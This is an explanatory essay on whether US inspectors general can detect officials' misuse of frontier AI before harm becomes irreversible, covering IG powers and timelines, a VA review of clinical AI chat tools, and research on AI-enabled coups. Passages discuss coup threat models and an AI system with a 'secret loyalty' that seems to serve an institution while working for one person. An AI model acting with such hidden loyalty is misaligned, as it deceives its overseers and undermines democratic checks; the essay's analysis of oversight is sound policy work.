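# Can inspectors general catch misuse of frontier AI in time?

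## What inspectors general can and cannot do

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent office inside a United States federal agency. The office audits the agency's programs, investigates its employees and contractors, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. By statute, seventy federal bodies have an IG, from the Department of Defense to the Denali Commission, a small development agency for Alaska. IGs are the executive branch's main internal check on its own officials, so they are natural candidates to police how those officials use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An official might, for example, use such a system to search citizens' records without authority or to draw up a list of political opponents to investigate. Whether an IG could catch such misuse before the damage is irreversible depends first on the law that created the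 office.

### The Inspector General Act

Congress first gave an inspector general (IG) to a single department, Health, Education, and Welfare, in 1976, after congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement there. The Department of Energy got one in 1977, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to twelve more agencies. The Act is now in Title 5 of the US Code and governs 63 of today's 70 IGs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, find that the job has changed little in fifty years: IGs investigate, audit, make findings, refer cases to prosecutors and recommend improvements.

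The IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three main types of review to look into the same complaint, that veterans wait too long for care. In a performance audit, the office examined waiting times across a regional network of medical facilities. In an inspection, which some offices call an evaluation, it looked at access to care in one health system in Alaska. In an investigation, it pursued employees at a medical center in North Carolina who had allegedly manipulated waiting times to meet targets. Audits require more evidence and documentation than inspections. An investigation can end in an indictment, a dismissal or a repayment, while audits and inspections end in recommendations. An IG could examine misuse of an AI system through any of these types of review. An audit might test whether an agency controls who can query the system, while an investigation would examine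 what one official did with it.

IGs have strong investigative powers. They may directly access their agency's records, subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath and hire their own staff. After some agencies refused to give their IGs certain files, Congress passed a law in 2016 that entitles IGs to full and prompt access, with a few listed exceptions, and lets them match data across agencies' computer systems. Their jurisdiction can also extend to contractors and grantees, which matters for frontier AI because private companies build it.

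IGs also run hotlines, and the law protects the identity of agency employees who complain to them. In fiscal year 2025, the offices processed 825,027 hotline complaints and closed 15,916 investigations, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from the IGs' coordinating body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). Several complaints may concern the same matter, and some may lead to an audit instead of an investigation. Still, the ratio of about fifty to one suggests that the offices must sort through many complaints to find those that warrant an investigation.

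An IG reports through several channels with different deadlines. The slowest is the semiannual report, which the IG must deliver to the agency head by April 30 and October 31. The head then has 30 days to pass it to Congress and another 60 to make it public. On that timetable, an abuse that an IG uncovers on October 1 might not appear in a public semiannual report until the end of the following July. Individual audit reports become public faster, since most IGs must post them online within three days of sending the final version to the agency head. An IG who has reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must inform the Attorney General "expeditiously".

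Inspectors general report emergencies through the seven-day letter. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code requires an IG who becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to report them immediately to the agency head. The head must forward the report to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days, and may add comments but not alter it. This process starts only once the IG knows of the problem, and the report goes first to the agency head, who may be responsible for that problem.

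### Where the powers end

An IG can recommend action and refer cases to prosecutors, but cannot veto a decision, halt an operation or order an official to act. After an audit, the agency's managers decide how to respond to the findings, which the Act calls a "management decision". "Final action" comes when they have completed whatever they decided was necessary. If they decide that nothing is necessary, the Act counts the matter as finished once they issue that decision. An IG who disagrees with a significant decision records the disagreement in the next semiannual report. Prosecutors decide whether to bring any case that an IG refers to them.

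IGs have some coercive power, but only over evidence and suspects. Since 2002, the law has let agents in certain IG offices carry firearms, make arrests without a warrant, and seek and execute search warrants. These agents could arrest an official who commits a crime with an AI system, but they could not order the agency to switch the system off. An agency head normally may not prohibit an IG's audit or investigation, though some, including the heads of Defense and the CIA, may do so in certain cases on national security grounds.

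Congress deliberately gave inspectors general no power to run programs. The House committee behind the 1976 office wanted one official in charge of audit and investigation who had "no program operating responsibilities". The 1978 Act kept this principle by letting an agency head transfer related offices to the IG, but not the running of programs. The Senate committee, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, saw an "inherent conflict of interest" when the person who runs a program also controls the people who audit it. An IG who ran programs would have the same conflict, which the office exists to remove.

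A second rule comes from the *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, which IG audits must follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own auditor, writes these standards. The Yellow Book warns auditors against "self-review", meaning judging work or decisions in which they had a part. It also bars them from taking on management's responsibilities, such as setting policy or approving transactions, for an agency they audit. An auditor who approved a decision has a reason to find it sound. Readers know this, so they would discount that auditor's clean report even if the auditor had been scrupulous.

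An IG who had to approve an agency's use of an AI system could not afterwards audit that use with much credibility. The rules do allow an IG to examine a program while it is running and to warn about it in public, but not to make the agency's decisions.

In response to large-scale fraud in pandemic relief, both the Biden and second Trump administrations involved IGs in designing anti-fraud programs. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of IGs within CIGIE, has developed an AI-driven engine to flag risky applications before an agency pays out, and CIGIE described plans to pilot it. The Congressional Research Service cautions that IGs may have to audit, and perhaps criticize, procedures they helped design.

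### One audit, from announcement to follow-up

An ordinary audit begins when the IG's office sends the agency a letter saying what it intends to examine, and the two then hold an opening meeting. To plan the audit, the auditors read the rules that govern the program, learn how it operates in practice and set the criteria they will judge it by. During fieldwork, which is often the longest stage, they pull records, test samples of transactions and interview staff, and they document each finding well enough for another auditor to check it. They then present the findings to the agency at a closing meeting, send it a draft report, and usually include its written reply in the final report.

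The Department of Agriculture's IG audited a relief program for farm and food workers in this way. The auditors examined how the Agricultural Marketing Service, which ran the program, had made sure that 15 grantees were using the money for authorized purposes before it paid them. The agency could not produce sufficient evidence. The auditors identified more than $548 million in "unsupported" costs and made four recommendations. By the time CIGIE described the case, the agency and the IG had reached a management decision on two of them.

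An unsupported cost is one that lacks adequate records. The auditors could establish that records were missing, but from that alone they could not tell where the money went or whether anyone had misspent it. An audit of an AI system would similarly depend on the audit log, the stored record of what users asked the system, what it answered and what it did. Without a log, an IG might be able to report little more than that the log was missing.

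Acting on an audit can take longer than the audit itself. The Act relies more on disclosure than on deadlines to get agencies to respond. An IG's semiannual report must list any report on which the agency returned no comment within 60 days. If an agency has not finished acting on an audit more than a year after deciding how to respond, it must explain why. The council's public tally recently showed about 12,400 open IG recommendations. Roughly 3,000 had been open for less than a year, 6,000 for between one and five years, and 2,000 for longer. An open recommendation does not always mean the agency has refused, since some require slow work such as replacing a computer system. But an IG cannot force an agency to carry out a recommendation.

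Many IG offices issue interim alerts, which are short warnings about urgent problems found during fieldwork, before the full report is ready. An alert usually covers one problem, and the audit continues after it goes out. If the alert recommends corrective action, the ordinary rule applies, and the IG must send it to the agency head and the relevant committees of Congress, and post it online within three days unless the law forbids disclosure. Unlike a seven-day letter, an alert does not require the problem to be flagrant.

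However, IGs can't issue an alert until they have done the work behind it. In June 2025, the IGs' pandemic committee issued a fraud alert about loan applications with potentially stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. Those applications had led to more than $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, most of which the government had made years before.

About 13,800 people did this work in fiscal year 2025. They issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports on a combined budget of about $3.9 billion, which excludes the intelligence agencies' IGs because their budgets are classified. CIGIE credits the offices with $65.6 billion in potential savings, but about $45 billion of that comes from audit recommendations, which save money only if agencies act on them. Eichenthal and colleagues observe that the usual measures of an IG's performance are arrests, indictments, savings and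 money recovered. These measures suit contract fraud but work less well when an official uses an AI system against citizens, which may cost the Treasury nothing.

IG offices' capacity has since fallen. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government, examines IG offices in the Cabinet departments. The average office lost 19% of its staff between December 2024 and May 2026, a period that included the President's mass dismissal of IGs. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024.

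The drop in reports is harder to interpret than the drop in staff. A count gives a review of a whole department the same weight as a review of one facility, as the Partnership for Public Service acknowledges. The half-year also included a 43-day government shutdown, which probably explains part of the decline. Neither factor explains the loss of staff, which more directly affects whether an office could take on a subject as technical as frontier AI.

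### The offices closest to frontier AI

The IGs most likely to encounter serious misuse of frontier AI are those in defense and intelligence, where oversight is split among several offices. The Department of Defense has a department-wide IG, but four intelligence agencies within it also have their own, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The CIA has an IG, and the intelligence community as a whole has another, who oversees the programs the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for. The Department of Energy's IG covers the national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and run some of the government's largest supercomputers.

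The IGs of the CIA and the intelligence community operate under their own statutes, outside the 1978 Act. They must produce seven-day letters, as most other IGs do, and each must certify in every semiannual report whether the office has had full and direct access to the information it needs. No law expressly requires either to publish audits or recommendations. If the CIA's IG found that officers had misused an AI system, the finding would go first to the agency's director and the congressional intelligence committees. The public might never hear of it, and the agency would then face little of the pressure that a published report can create.

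Jurisdiction also limits IGs, because each one normally reviews only its own agency's programs. If the NSA ran a model on data from the Department of Homeland Security to advise military commanders, at least three IGs would each have authority over part of the arrangement, and they would have to coordinate to review all of it.

Congress has sometimes created a special IG, a temporary office that follows one program through every agency involved. The best-known, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, could audit the entire government's effort to train Afghan forces, while the Defense Department's IG could examine only the military's share. Others have overseen the Treasury's rescue of the banks after 2008 and its pandemic lending. Special IGs must report every quarter, instead of twice a year like ordinary IGs. None is operating now, but Congress could create one for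 AI. If it were set up like the earlier ones, it could examine work across agencies but could not block a decision.

GAO does similar work from outside the executive branch. It serves Congress, takes requests from members and can start its own projects. It can also work across agencies without a special statute. *Fraud Watchdogs* (Shuppy and Moller, 2025) describes how GAO and IGs build on each other's work. For example, GAO may examine whether waste that an IG found in one agency is also occurring across the government. In fiscal year 2025, GAO issued 671 products and made 1,833 new recommendations (GAO, 2026). Agencies can decline these recommendations, just as they can decline an IG's. Unlike IGs, GAO can also rule on protests from companies that object to how an agency is awarding a contract, and sue the executive branch for illegally withholding money that Congress has appropriated.

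### When an overseer sees a decision, and what the overseer can do

Those two roles differ from an audit in timing and in power. An overseer may see a decision before it takes effect, while officials are carrying it out, or after they have finished. The overseer may be able to stop the decision, delay it, or only report on it. Seven of the nine possible combinations of timing and power exist.

| | Report | Delay | Stop |
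|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | An IG reviews a proposed regulation | A protest to GAO holds up the award of a contract | A judge refuses a search warrant |
| **During** | An IG sends a seven-day letter about a continuing abuse | A protest to GAO suspends work on a contract already signed | A court, in a suit by GAO, orders an agency to release funds |
| **After** | An IG audits a completed grant program | None | None |

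The top left cell shows that IGs' work is not purely retrospective. The U.S. Code requires every IG to review proposed legislation and regulations that affect the agency. However, it directs IGs to put their recommendations in the semiannual report, so an IG who relied on that report alone could easily comment after a rule had taken effect.

The power to delay a contract doesn't settle a dispute, but it gives someone time to examine the contract before it is awarded or completed. Under a 1984 statute, a timely contract protest generally freezes the award, or the work if it has begun, until GAO rules, which it must normally do within 100 days. The agency can override the freeze if it finds that urgent circumstances require it to go ahead.

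Stopping power, the legal authority to halt or block an action, usually belongs to someone other than the person who found the problem. In a case about withheld funds, GAO can only ask a judge, who decides. Prior approval means that the law requires an outside body's consent before an action may begin. IGs are subject to it themselves, since their agents need a judge's warrant for most searches. Embedded oversight, in which people or software inside an operation monitor decisions as officials make them, belongs in the middle row. How far to the right it belongs depends on the authority that comes with the post, since an observer with no power to intervene can only report.

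The two cells are empty by definition, because nobody can delay or stop an action that is already complete. An authority can sometimes reverse one. For example, when an agency agrees with its IG that a grantee should not have charged a cost to the government, the agency can demand the money back. Reversal works well for money but poorly for a disclosed secret or a missile strike.

IGs can act in all three rows of the table but only in its left-hand column, and most of their work is reviewing decisions that have already been made. In most cases, existing law would let an IG examine an agency's AI system earlier, while officials were still using it. Letting the IG delay or stop that use would require a new statute and would conflict with the rules that keep IGs from managing the programs they audit.

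## The case that review after the fact comes too late

People who worry about the worst uses of frontier AI think a review that begins after the decision will often come too late. They accept that audits and investigations can uncover wrongdoing, but they expect AI to let officials do some kinds of damage faster than a reviewer can respond, and they think some of this damage will be permanent.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They conclude that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup. Cullen O'Keefe, writing about government use of AI more broadly in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), argues that approval in advance will be at least as important as retrospective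 review because of the speed and scale at which AI can act. Neither work discusses IGs, but both arguments apply to them fairly directly.

### What AI changes

The argument begins with speed. Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They estimate that one such system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, and that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions of copies. Today, anyone trying to build a private army would need many workers for a long time, and somebody would notice. If AI systems designed the weapons and robots built them, the work would go faster and fewer people would know about it. No AI system could do this when their paper appeared in April 2025, so their argument is about what more capable systems would make possible.

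Some computer operations are already too fast for a person to interrupt. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a security company's record of an intruder moving from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. A person cannot notice the problem, evaluate it, tell a superior and act in that time. However, most abuses of public power would probably take longer than a network attack, because they involve orders, budgets and victims who may resist.

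AI could also replace the employees who would otherwise object. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections. They therefore have good reason to resist an illegal order. An AI system built simply to obey would not be deterred by prison or conscience. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. One case doesn't show how often refusal works, but these commanders acted during the crisis, when an audit would have been of little use.

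IGs would lose sources of tips as well as this check on illegal orders. If an AI system does work that twenty people used to do, there are twenty fewer people who might report a problem. An IG could then take longer to learn of an abuse that was also happening faster.

Better records might make up for some of this loss. *Policy ideas* argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can search. Davidson and colleagues also suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. But the records would help an IG only if someone kept them and let the IG see them. Government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data, so the agency under review may hold the only copy.

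Scale makes the problem worse. A corrupt official acting alone can usually do limited harm, but an AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, and whoever writes its instructions would influence every case it handles. O'Keefe therefore thinks the design of such a system would matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate must confirm. Governments also have legal powers they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would remove that limit, and Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could use it to expand surveillance or enforce the law selectively against opponents.

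A system that keeps changing is also hard to assess at any single moment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, which relies largely on information that companies report before they put a system on the market. The paper argues that this information may be accurate at the time and still miss the most important effects of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent's behavior depends on its tools and permissions, which can change after the report. An annual audit would have this weakness, but so would a single approval in advance.

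The last step in the argument is that some results are irreversible. A successful coup could remove the people who would have to act on an IG's report, or leave them powerless, so even an accurate report would not restore the previous government. Past rulers who seized power still needed soldiers and officials to keep it. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could free a ruler from this dependence by replacing even the allies who helped with the coup, and that such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely.

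The paper supports this step with reasoning and fictional scenarios, because nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and it gives no probability. The argument is a reason to prepare for an extreme case, but it provides little evidence about how much of officials' misuse of AI would be irreversible.

### The timing condition

All of this can be put as a simple condition. The window is the time between the start of a misuse and the point after which nobody can undo it. A review prevents the irreversible harm only if:

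*detection time + inquiry time + time to act < window*

Response time has three parts. Detection time runs from the start of the misuse until the IG learns of it. Inquiry time runs from then until the IG has enough evidence to warn someone. Time to act runs from the warning until someone with the power to stop the misuse does so. Even a response within the window can fail, for example if the official has a second way into the system.

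In an invented example, an official uses an agency's AI system to work out the identities of confidential informants from scattered records, and plans to sell the list in 30 days. After the sale, nobody can make the names secret again. On day 10, a colleague tips off the IG. The table compares four ways the case could go, assuming that a willing agency head needs 7 days to cut off the official's access and secure the list.

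| | IG gets the tip | IG issues a warning | Agency head acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12-month audit** | Day 10 | Day 375 | Day 382 | 352 days too late |
| **Interim alert** | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 27 | 3 days to spare |
| **Interim alert after a later tip** | Day 14 | Day 24 | Day 31 | 1 day too late |
| **Interim alert, but the head refuses to act** | Day 10 | Day 20 | Never | The sale goes ahead |

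The full audit would fail even if the tip arrived on the first day, because the inquiry alone takes longer than the window. The interim alert narrowly succeeds. It would have failed if the colleague had waited four more days, or if the only witness had been an AI system that reported nothing.

The last row is the most worrying, because the agency head may be protecting the official or may be the one selling the list. The head could not bury an alert that recommended corrective action, since Congress would receive it too. But a congressional committee cannot order an agency to stop, so someone would have to get a court order or a new law within ten days. An IG can therefore meet a short deadline when a subordinate is responsible and the head wants to end the misuse, but even a very fast IG may not be able to stop it in time when the head is involved.

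IGs sometimes work this quickly. After a hotline tip, the IG for the intelligence community inspected the office that prepares the Director of National Intelligence's staff to keep working in an emergency. The deadline was the President's State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. According to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), managers made several changes before the speech in response to interim feedback and agreed with all nine of the IG's recommendations. This case corresponds to the table's second row. But the inspection concerned readiness and working conditions, so managers probably had less reason to resist than an official accused of abusing power would have.

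An IG can also warn the public while a problem is still unfolding. On February 10, 2025, the IG of the US Agency for International Development published a five-page advisory, which did not require a full audit, about the effects of staff cuts and a pause in foreign aid. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the advisory identified risks to the distribution of $8.2 billion in humanitarian funds that the agency had committed but not yet paid out.

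Working faster can also mean working with less evidence. The intelligence community's current IG, Christopher Fox, described this problem in a *Statement for the Record* (2026) to the House Intelligence Committee. By law, Fox had 14 days to decide whether a whistleblower's complaint was urgent and credible. At the deadline, Fox was not confident that investigators had obtained the evidence they needed, and blamed resistance from the agency involved. An IG who issues an alert after ten days' work runs the same risk, and may accuse an innocent official or miss the most serious part of the misuse.

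Fox told the committee that oversight could become "a ritual performed after the damage is done", and said that agencies' delaying tactics can stretch an investigation of weeks into months or years. O'Keefe and Davidson and colleagues take a similar position, but Fox draws a different conclusion. Fox wants Congress to give the office criminal investigators and enforceable access to records, which would shorten the response time. O'Keefe wants part of the review to happen before agencies deploy the riskiest AI systems, by having Congress approve them first.

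### A single act or a continuing abuse

The condition is strictest for a single irreversible act. In the invented example, an IG who is one day late saves none of the informants, however good the investigation. An IG who is one day late would also fail to stop a coup.

Many abuses of power, though, consist of smaller acts that officials repeat over months or years. O'Keefe imagines an AI system that combines information from across the government, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. A malicious government could use it to scrutinize its opponents while ignoring its allies. Suppose, for illustration, that the system wrongly singles out 100 people a month. Over five years, it would harm 6,000 people. If an IG's report led Congress or a court to end the program after 18 months, it would harm 1,800 instead.

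The report comes too late for the first 1,800 people, some of whom may have lost their jobs or gone to prison, but it still prevents most of the harm. In a case like this, finishing a month sooner protects another 100 people, and there is no day after which the IG's work becomes pointless. The argument that review comes too late is therefore much weaker for continuing misuse than for a single act.

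Continuing misuse also leaves more evidence. One investigation of an opposition politician may look reasonable, but a comparison of 1,000 cases could show that the system rarely investigates the governing party. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an AI auditor could in theory check every decision another AI system makes and pass suspicious patterns to people, whereas human reviewers can check only a sample. Davidson and colleagues similarly say that some signs of attempts to misuse AI for a coup may become visible only over many sessions. They therefore recommend that AI developers log how people use their systems and review the logs later, in addition to monitoring use in real time.

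*Policy ideas* makes a similar distinction about tools that help citizens organize against a concentration of power. It says these tools would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, but could matter a lot if leaders weakened the checks on their power gradually. The same seems true of IGs' reports, which need time to reach people who can act on them.

However, a continuing abuse can become irreversible. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a head of state uses AI to win elections, watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. The leader then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Eventually the leader can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. An IG could investigate many of these steps while they were under way, but its reports would have less effect as the courts, the legislature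 and the opposition grew weaker. By the fourth year, a report that might have led to hearings and a new law in the first might lead to nothing.

Delay matters most when the misuse weakens the people who could stop it. If officials use AI to deny benefits unfairly, the courts and Congress are as able to respond after two years as they were at the start. But when officials use it against judges, legislators or journalists, even gradual abuse leaves only a limited time to respond, and nobody can say in advance how long.

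### Abuse that no rule forbids

Even a review that finishes in time may miss an abuse if it checks only whether officials obeyed the law. The prosecution system O'Keefe imagines, for example, uses information the government holds lawfully, such as purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications. The warrants may be valid, and the people it identifies may really have committed crimes. The abuse lies in the choice of whom to examine, so an auditor who checked each search and warrant separately might find nothing wrong. The victims would also have trouble in court, because selective or vindictive prosecution is a hard defense to win.

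O'Keefe has argued that the government should use AI systems designed to follow the law, and still supports the idea. But O'Keefe now stresses that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. A system that exploits a loophole is still following the law. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually works for one person. Creating such a system may not be illegal in itself, and an AI company's chief executive could do it well before any government agency bought the system.

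This objection applies most strongly to audits of legal compliance, but IGs can look at more than that. The intelligence community's IG, for instance, has a statutory duty to investigate complaints of mismanagement and abuse of authority as well as violations of law. An IG could therefore report that an agency was using lawful methods to single out the president's critics. After such a report, though, prosecutors might have no crime to pursue, and the agency head could reply that everyone had followed the rules. Congress could change the rules, but that would take more time.

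An earlier review would not necessarily do better. A judge deciding on a warrant before a search also applies existing law, and might well approve a lawful search of a political opponent. The gap comes from the reviewer's standard, so it remains whether the review happens before or after the decision. If a system needed Congress's approval in advance, legislators would have more freedom than a judge, because they could reject it for reasons that no statute mentions.

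### The 2019 warning

Concern that oversight would not keep up with AI predates today's frontier systems. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's IG, raised it in a *Semiannual Report* (2019). He wrote that public reports described plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, but that there was little sign that overseeing it was a high priority. None of the four main investment objectives in the intelligence agencies' AI strategy explicitly mentioned oversight. Atkinson warned that this "investment asymmetry" could lead to an "accountability deficit", in which overseers lacked the people and tools to judge whether the agencies' uses of AI were legal and their analysis was sound.

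Atkinson did not estimate how much the agencies were spending on oversight, so the size of the gap was unclear. The warning was not mainly about speed, but underinvestment slows both detection and inquiry. An office without the right tools may not notice a problem in an AI system's audit log, and an office without technical staff will need longer to understand the log.

The office made better oversight of AI one of its five objectives. It briefed members of Congress and planned to train IG staff and assess how much the agencies were investing in oversight. It also brought in AI experts to speak to the IGs of other intelligence agencies, Strout reported in the defense news site C4ISRNET. After leaving government, Atkinson wrote in *Deep integrity*, an opinion piece in The Hill, that there had been some progress but the concern remained. Atkinson wanted the government to quickly spend much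 more on overseeing AI, without spending less on AI itself or slowing down.

Seven years after the warning, the office's record on AI is mixed. Its contacts with Congress about how the Director of National Intelligence's office was adopting AI led to several new provisions in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. But between October 2025 and March 2026, it completed five audits and inspections and had twelve more under way. None of those described in the unclassified report is specifically about AI, though some may involve AI because the report gives few details of the more sensitive projects.

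The office also has trouble getting the records it would need. It has a legal right to them, but the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reports that it lacks the technical means to retrieve most records held outside the Director's own office. It often has to request them from parts of an agency that may be close to, or even led by, the people under investigation. If the evidence of misuse were in an AI system's audit log, those people could delay the request or conceal what the log contained.

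Spending may now be moving further in the direction Atkinson feared. The House Intelligence Committee has approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would significantly increase funding for access to frontier AI models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. The bill would also expand oversight authorities. But the President's budget for the same year proposes steep cuts to IG offices across the government, according to Chris Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, which draws on agencies' budget documents. If Congress agreed to both, some IGs might have more authority to examine AI but fewer people to do it.

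## The case for relying on inspectors general

Several proposals for overseeing government AI would build on inspectors general (IGs) instead of replacing them. IGs already work inside the agencies adopting frontier AI and have a legal right to those agencies' records, including classified ones. They also run hotlines, so they could start investigating as soon as someone reported misuse. A new oversight body would first need Congress to grant it similar powers, then have to hire staff and get them security clearances.

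This access matters most where agencies work in secret. Someone who suspects that an intelligence agency is using AI to track them will have trouble suing. A court will usually want evidence that the agency harmed them personally, and the government can withhold that evidence as a state secret. In *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar (2012) points out that IGs can examine such material without having to prove individual harm or overcome a state secrets claim.

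Some agency heads can block a review on national security grounds, but they have rarely done so. The Attorney General, for example, must give written reasons for blocking one, which then go to Congress, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All*. Sinnar (2015) found in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* that only the Justice Department had used such a power by 2015, and only once. Agencies have more often slowed IGs down by handing over information late.

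An IG's findings also give other people something to act on. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* argues that IGs bring about change mainly by publicizing misconduct, provoking Congress, generating bad press and referring cases to law enforcement. On this view, an IG doesn't need the power to stop misuse as long as someone who has that power reads the report and wants to act.

### Five reviews after September 11

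In the Stanford Law Review article *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), Sinnar assessed how well inspector general oversight works by examining five reviews of counterterrorism practices at the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense and the CIA. The reviews covered the detention of hundreds of immigrants after the 2001 attacks, the FBI's collection of phone and email records, the CIA's interrogations, the transfer of a Canadian citizen to Syria, and the military's monitoring of protests inside the United States.

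The phone records case is the best evidence for relying on IGs. The FBI had persuaded phone companies hundreds of times to hand over customers' records by sending "exigent letters", which falsely claimed that the FBI had already requested grand jury subpoenas and that an emergency required immediate action. The customers didn't know, so they couldn't sue. The Justice Department's IG exposed the practice in 2007, and the FBI banned it. The inquiry had reduced the abuse even before the report came out, because the FBI sent far fewer of the letters once it knew that the IG was investigating.

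A secret report can have some effect too. In 2004 the CIA's IG criticized interrogations that had gone beyond even the permissive legal advice behind them. Officers had waterboarded one detainee 183 times. The Bush administration kept the report from the public, but it reportedly helped persuade the Justice Department's lawyers to withdraw their approval of coercive methods. Under new leadership, the same legal office later approved harsh interrogations again. Years later, Attorney General Eric Holder said that reading the report had helped convince him to reopen criminal investigations.

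IGs can also criticize conduct that no court has found illegal, which partly answers the worry that officials will use AI to abuse power within the law. After the 2001 attacks, it was unclear whether the government could keep holding immigrants for investigation past a statutory deadline for removing them, but government lawyers said it could. The Justice Department's IG still reported in 2003 that officials had indiscriminately labeled people as terrorism suspects and held many of them in harsh conditions. The department disciplined prison guards, and the findings helped some former detainees win compensation.

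Sinnar found that even the strongest reviews mostly led to no repercussions for senior officials, no remedy for most victims and no significant new limits on what agencies could do. IGs generally did not recommend disciplining an agency's leaders, even when they blamed those leaders for serious mismanagement. After the FBI banned exigent letters, it claimed a new legal basis for asking phone companies for records. The IG asked Congress to control its use, but Congress had not acted by 2012.

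Sinnar's explanation is that IGs rely on agencies and Congress to carry out reforms, and politicians have little to gain from defending unpopular groups such as immigrants and foreigners. If an agency used an AI model against a group with little political support, an IG might likewise describe the abuse accurately and see little change.

The five reviews also varied in quality. Homeland Security's IG reviewed the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian whom the United States sent to Syria. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights (2008), a legal advocacy group, the public received a one-page summary more than four years after that review began. Sinnar cites delayed access to information as one reason the review took so long.

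Much depended on who the IG was. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's IG from 2001 to 2011, chose to investigate civil liberties far more widely than Congress had required. From 2006, the Justice IG's office listed the protection of rights among the department's top management challenges every year. The IGs of State, Defense and Homeland Security never did so in the years Sinnar examined, not even the Defense IG after the scandal over abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. IGs have wide freedom to choose their subjects, so an IG with no interest in AI could leave it largely alone.

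Sinnar's 2015 article compares the Justice Department's IG with the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office, which advises officials while they make policy. In 2009 the office objected to an intelligence bulletin on right-wing extremism, but the department issued it anyway. The office gained authority to review such reports only after news of the bulletin infuriated Republicans in Congress. Sinnar concludes that independent reviewers may be better than internal advisers at reforming policy, because they can bring in pressure from Congress and the public.

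That does favor IGs, but it concerns changing a policy, which can take years. An adviser who loses the argument at least knows about the decision before it takes effect. The Justice Department's IG won larger reforms, but only after the FBI had obtained many people's records.

### The Veterans Affairs review of AI chat tools

These cases predate frontier AI, but a more recent one shows how an IG's office reviews AI itself. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, examined VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The department gave both general-purpose chat tools to its medical staff. Clinicians could enter patient information and ask for a draft clinical note or a summary of a patient's care. The review concerned careless deployment, and nobody accused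 an official of abusing power.

The inspectors interviewed leaders of VA's health and technology offices and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They also looked at 135 prompts, or instructions to the AI, that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools.

The review found that VA had left out safeguards it already used elsewhere. White House policy requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. VA did this for Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not for the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing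 pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may be wrong. One leader said that official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

VA's AI leaders had also introduced the tools without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety. VA had no way to tell which medical records AI had helped to write. The inspectors searched VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This does not show that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and a safety manager might file an AI error under its effect on the patient without noticing the cause. As in the audit of farm relief payments, missing records limited what the inspectors could conclude.

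The VA Office of Inspector General warned in an interim alert, part of its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the Veterans Health Administration had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

| Date | Event | Days since the review opened |
|---|---|---|
| **October 14, 2025** | The IG's office opens the review | 0 |
| **January 5, 2026** | Health managers receive a draft of the alert | 83 |
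| **January 15, 2026** | The office publishes the alert | 93 |
| **February 5, 2026** | Inspectors finish analyzing the evidence | 114 |
| **May 19, 2026** | The health administration replies to the draft report | 217 |
| **June 11, 2026** | The office publishes the full report | 240 |
| **April 2027** | VA's target for completing all three recommendations | About 550 |

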